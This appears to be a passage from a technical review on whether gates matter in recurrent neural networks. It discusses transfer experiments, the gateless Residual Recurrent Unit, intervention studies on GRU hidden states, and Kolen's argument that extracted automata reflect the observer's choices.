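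Another experiment tested how far this learning transfers. The relevant symbols came from {0, 1} in half of the strings and from {2, 3} in the other half, and only the second group had easy examples. Without transfer, the best expected accuracy is 100 per cent on the second group and 50 per cent on the first, or 75 per cent overall. GRUs and LSTMs exceeded 75 per cent on long strings, but their accuracy on the first group was lower than when that group had its own easy examples. According to Fan, learning to ignore irrelevant symbols improves accuracy on both groups, but the network still needs examples containing 0 and 1 to learn that those symbols are relevant.

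These experiments show that gates are not sufficient, since the same cell succeeds or fails depending on its training strings. They also suggest how to avoid the homunculus problem. In this task, a gate only has to distinguish relevant symbols from irrelevant ones, which it can do from the current symbol without any memory. The three-zeros language makes the problem harder to avoid, because a gate that opens only at the third zero must depend on whether two zeros came before. Fan did not test such a task.

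The parity result of van Rossem and Saxe challenges the view that networks need gates to learn long-range memory. Fan's two-symbol task is a parity task with irrelevant symbols added. Van Rossem and Saxe's ungated network learned parity from short strings and was accurate at 100 times the length at which Fan's SRN failed. The networks differed in size and training data, so this is not a controlled comparison. A fairer test would train Fan's SRN on short strings of every length. If it then solved the hard strings of 100 symbols, the choice of training data would matter more than the gates.

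### A cell without gates

In 2023, Zakovskis, Draguns and colleagues, in *Gates Are Not What You Need in RNNs*, presented a cell called the Residual Recurrent Unit (RRU), which updates its state by

$$h_t = \sigma(S) \odot h_{t-1} + Z \odot c_t.$$

A small feed-forward network computes $c_t$ from the current input and the old state. Training sets the scaling vectors $S$ and $Z$, which then stay the same for every input. Since a gate must be recomputed at each step, $\sigma(S)$ is not a gate, even though its values lie between 0 and 1 and multiply the memory.

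With the same number of weights, the RRU did better than both the GRU and the LSTM on 10 of 11 tasks. These are some of the results:

| Task | RRU | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn TreeBank, next word (perplexity, lower is better) | 102.56 | 122.21 | 140.35 |
| IMDB film reviews (accuracy) | 87.20% | 87.04% | 85.89% |
| Handwritten digits, one pixel at a time (accuracy) | 98.74% | 98.36% | 92.88% |
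| The same digits with the pixels reordered (accuracy) | 97.67% | 98.68% | 97.39% |

The score of 10 out of 11 is weaker evidence against gates than it seems. Zakovskis and colleagues tuned the training settings fully on only five tasks, and the lead on film reviews is tiny. Their LSTM also did poorly on the Penn TreeBank, where Li and colleagues' LSTM reached a perplexity of 57.3. Features other than the lack of gates may have helped the RRU, including normalisation and an extra layer inside the cell.

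The RRU also keeps an important part of a gated cell, the path that carries a scaled copy of the old state forward. Setting the scale to 1, so that the cell always kept its whole old state, worsened its next-character prediction on the Penn TreeBank from 1.32 to 2.25 bits per character. The results suggest that a good cell needs some control over how much of its old state it keeps, but that this control need not depend on the input.

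A particular LSTM may depend on its gates even if recurrent networks in general don't need them. The RRU results are therefore relevant to the design of new cells but provide little evidence of how an existing gated network works. The benchmarks also included no regular languages, so they don't show whether the RRU would learn a clean automaton.

### Gates as a clue to the mechanism

Csordás and colleagues' work on GRUs that repeat sequences shows how gate values can lead to an explanation. They first suspected that the hidden state stores the symbol at each position in a separate set of directions. To test this, they trained a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced the dimensions for some positions with values from another sequence. If they were right, the GRU would output the corresponding mixture of the two sequences.

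They tested two other ideas with similar interventions. One was that each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own directions, and the other was that each position has its own scale. The table gives the percentage of sequences that came out as intended, by number of hidden units:

| What the intervention assumes | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each position has its own directions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
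| Each pair of neighbours has its own directions | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Each position has its own scale | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Neither kind of direction explained the two smallest GRUs. The idea of scales came from their gradually closing update gates.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the update gate is 1 for the first symbol, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third, and call the three candidates $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. The hidden state is then

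$$0.891\,u_1 + 0.099\,u_2 + 0.01\,u_3.$$

The largest part of the GRU's hidden state, $u_1$, determines the first output. The GRU receives that output as its next input and can then subtract $u_1$ from its state, which leaves $u_2$ as the largest part. In GRUs with 64 units, a decoder that did not take each output back as input could not read the sequence from the hidden state. When Csordás and colleagues removed the learned scaling from their intervention, the intervention's success rate fell from 87 to 21 per cent.

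The gates were therefore essential to finding this mechanism, but a description of the gates alone would explain only how the symbols get their scales, not how the GRU retrieves them.

The scale intervention also worked on the largest GRUs, which do keep each position in its own directions. Interventions based on two different descriptions of the same networks therefore succeeded, at rates of 94 and 100 per cent. Csordás and colleagues suspect this happened because the gates close in sequence in GRUs of every size, so a change of scale can imitate the sharper pattern. Likewise, a successful intervention on a gate would be good evidence for one description but would not rule out others.

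### Whether the observer creates the automaton

An extracted automaton may partly reflect the choices of the person who extracts it. One of two reasons Kolen gave for this in *Fool's Gold* (1993) is that neighbouring states diverge, as described earlier. His example network has three units and no changing input, and it outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from 1,000 points in a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some points gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region in which the network's state moves. Even very close states can therefore lead to different outputs, and dividing the space more finely only delays the split.

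Kolen's other reason concerns a point that moves round a circle at a constant speed. At regular intervals, an observer records whether the point is to the left (l) or right (r) of a line, which gives runs of r's followed by runs of l's of almost equal length. The records for all possible speeds form a context-free language that a finite automaton cannot recognise. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the language becomes context-sensitive, which is harder still to recognise. The motion is the same in both cases, so Kolen concluded that the complexity comes from how the observer measures the motion.

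The circle argument is weaker against a network that accepts or rejects strings. The network's output function divides its states into accepting and rejecting ones, so the observer doesn't have to choose that division. If the network accepts a regular language, that language determines the minimal automaton, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Kolen also combines records from points at every speed. A single point produces at most three different pairs of runs, which form a regular language because every finite set of strings is regular.

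However, the observer chooses how many clusters to divide the network's hidden states into, and this choice affects any explanation of the gates. Eight clusters give different arrows in the automaton than four, so the gate values are grouped differently. One can check whether a finding depends on this choice by repeating the analysis with several numbers of clusters, both before and after minimising the automaton.

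The best reply to the argument about diverging states is the theory of when extraction works in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996). It shows that if a network performs a finite-state computation robustly, so that small disturbances don't change the answers, it must organise its state space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton. Vectors may still drift apart within a region that corresponds to one state, but they cannot drift into a region that requires different answers. Kolen's example network is therefore not performing a robust finite-state computation, which leaves the question of whether trained networks do.

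Tests on long strings suggest that many trained networks keep nearby states from diverging quickly. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000. If nearby states had diverged as fast as in Kolen's example, errors would probably have appeared at much shorter lengths.

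High fidelity on long strings is evidence of stability too, but it can't show that the clusters are right, because automata built from different clusters can give the same answers.

The researcher's choices can matter even for methods that don't rely on clusters. Dave and colleagues extracted 16,000 automata and found that the results depended heavily on the initial counterexamples. A completed $L^*$ search gives the same automaton regardless of the counterexamples, so many of these searches probably stopped too early.

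Kolen accepted that the network's dynamics may not matter to an engineer who wants only the automaton and throws the network away. But those dynamics matter to anyone who wants to explain the gates.

### Which disagreements are real

Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, classify neural networks separately by how their states change and by how training assigns credit for errors, since the same dynamics can go with different training methods. This distinction removes much of the dispute about gates, because an account of what a network computes doesn't compete with an account of how training found it. Each view still makes claims that evidence could contradict:

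| View | Question it answers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The automaton is the explanation | What does the network compute? | Networks with the same automaton differ on long or noisy strings, and their gates predict the difference |
| Gates control the dynamics | How does the network keep and change its state? | Trained networks keep information for hundreds of steps while their gates let new content overwrite the old at every step |
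| Gates matter mainly for learning | Why could training find this solution? | Ungated networks learn the same long-range tasks from the same data, or trained networks fail when constants replace their gates |
| The observer creates the automaton | Do the extracted states exist in the network? | Very different ways of dividing the states give the same automaton and the same pattern of gate values |

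The first two views conflict over whether describing the gates improves predictions of a network's behavior. Hao's two networks share an automaton but respond differently to a vector of zeros. A defender of the automaton can reply that this vector isn't a symbol of the language. That reply would fail for a network whose record of three zeros fades on long strings, because every symbol in those strings is valid. The automaton would then be accurate only up to some length, and predicting that length would require the gate and the candidate.

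What gates do after training is also disputed. If they matter only for learning, a trained network should still work when a constant replaces each gate. Fan does not claim that gates matter only for learning, and the results suggest otherwise, since the successful GRU's update gate distinguished relevant symbols from irrelevant ones at the end of training. Lobacheva and colleagues found that most gates in a character-prediction network kept varying even under a penalty that pushed them towards constants. Neither result proves that the networks needed the variation.

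Fan's GRU would be a good network for testing this, by replacing each unit's update gate with its average over all symbols and running the hard strings again. If that average were 0.2, a unit would lose a fifth of its old value at every step, and after 98 irrelevant symbols almost nothing of the first relevant one would remain unless the candidate restored it. A large drop in accuracy would show that the trained network still depends on changes in its gates. If accuracy stayed the same, the network would no longer depend on those changes, even if they had helped it learn.
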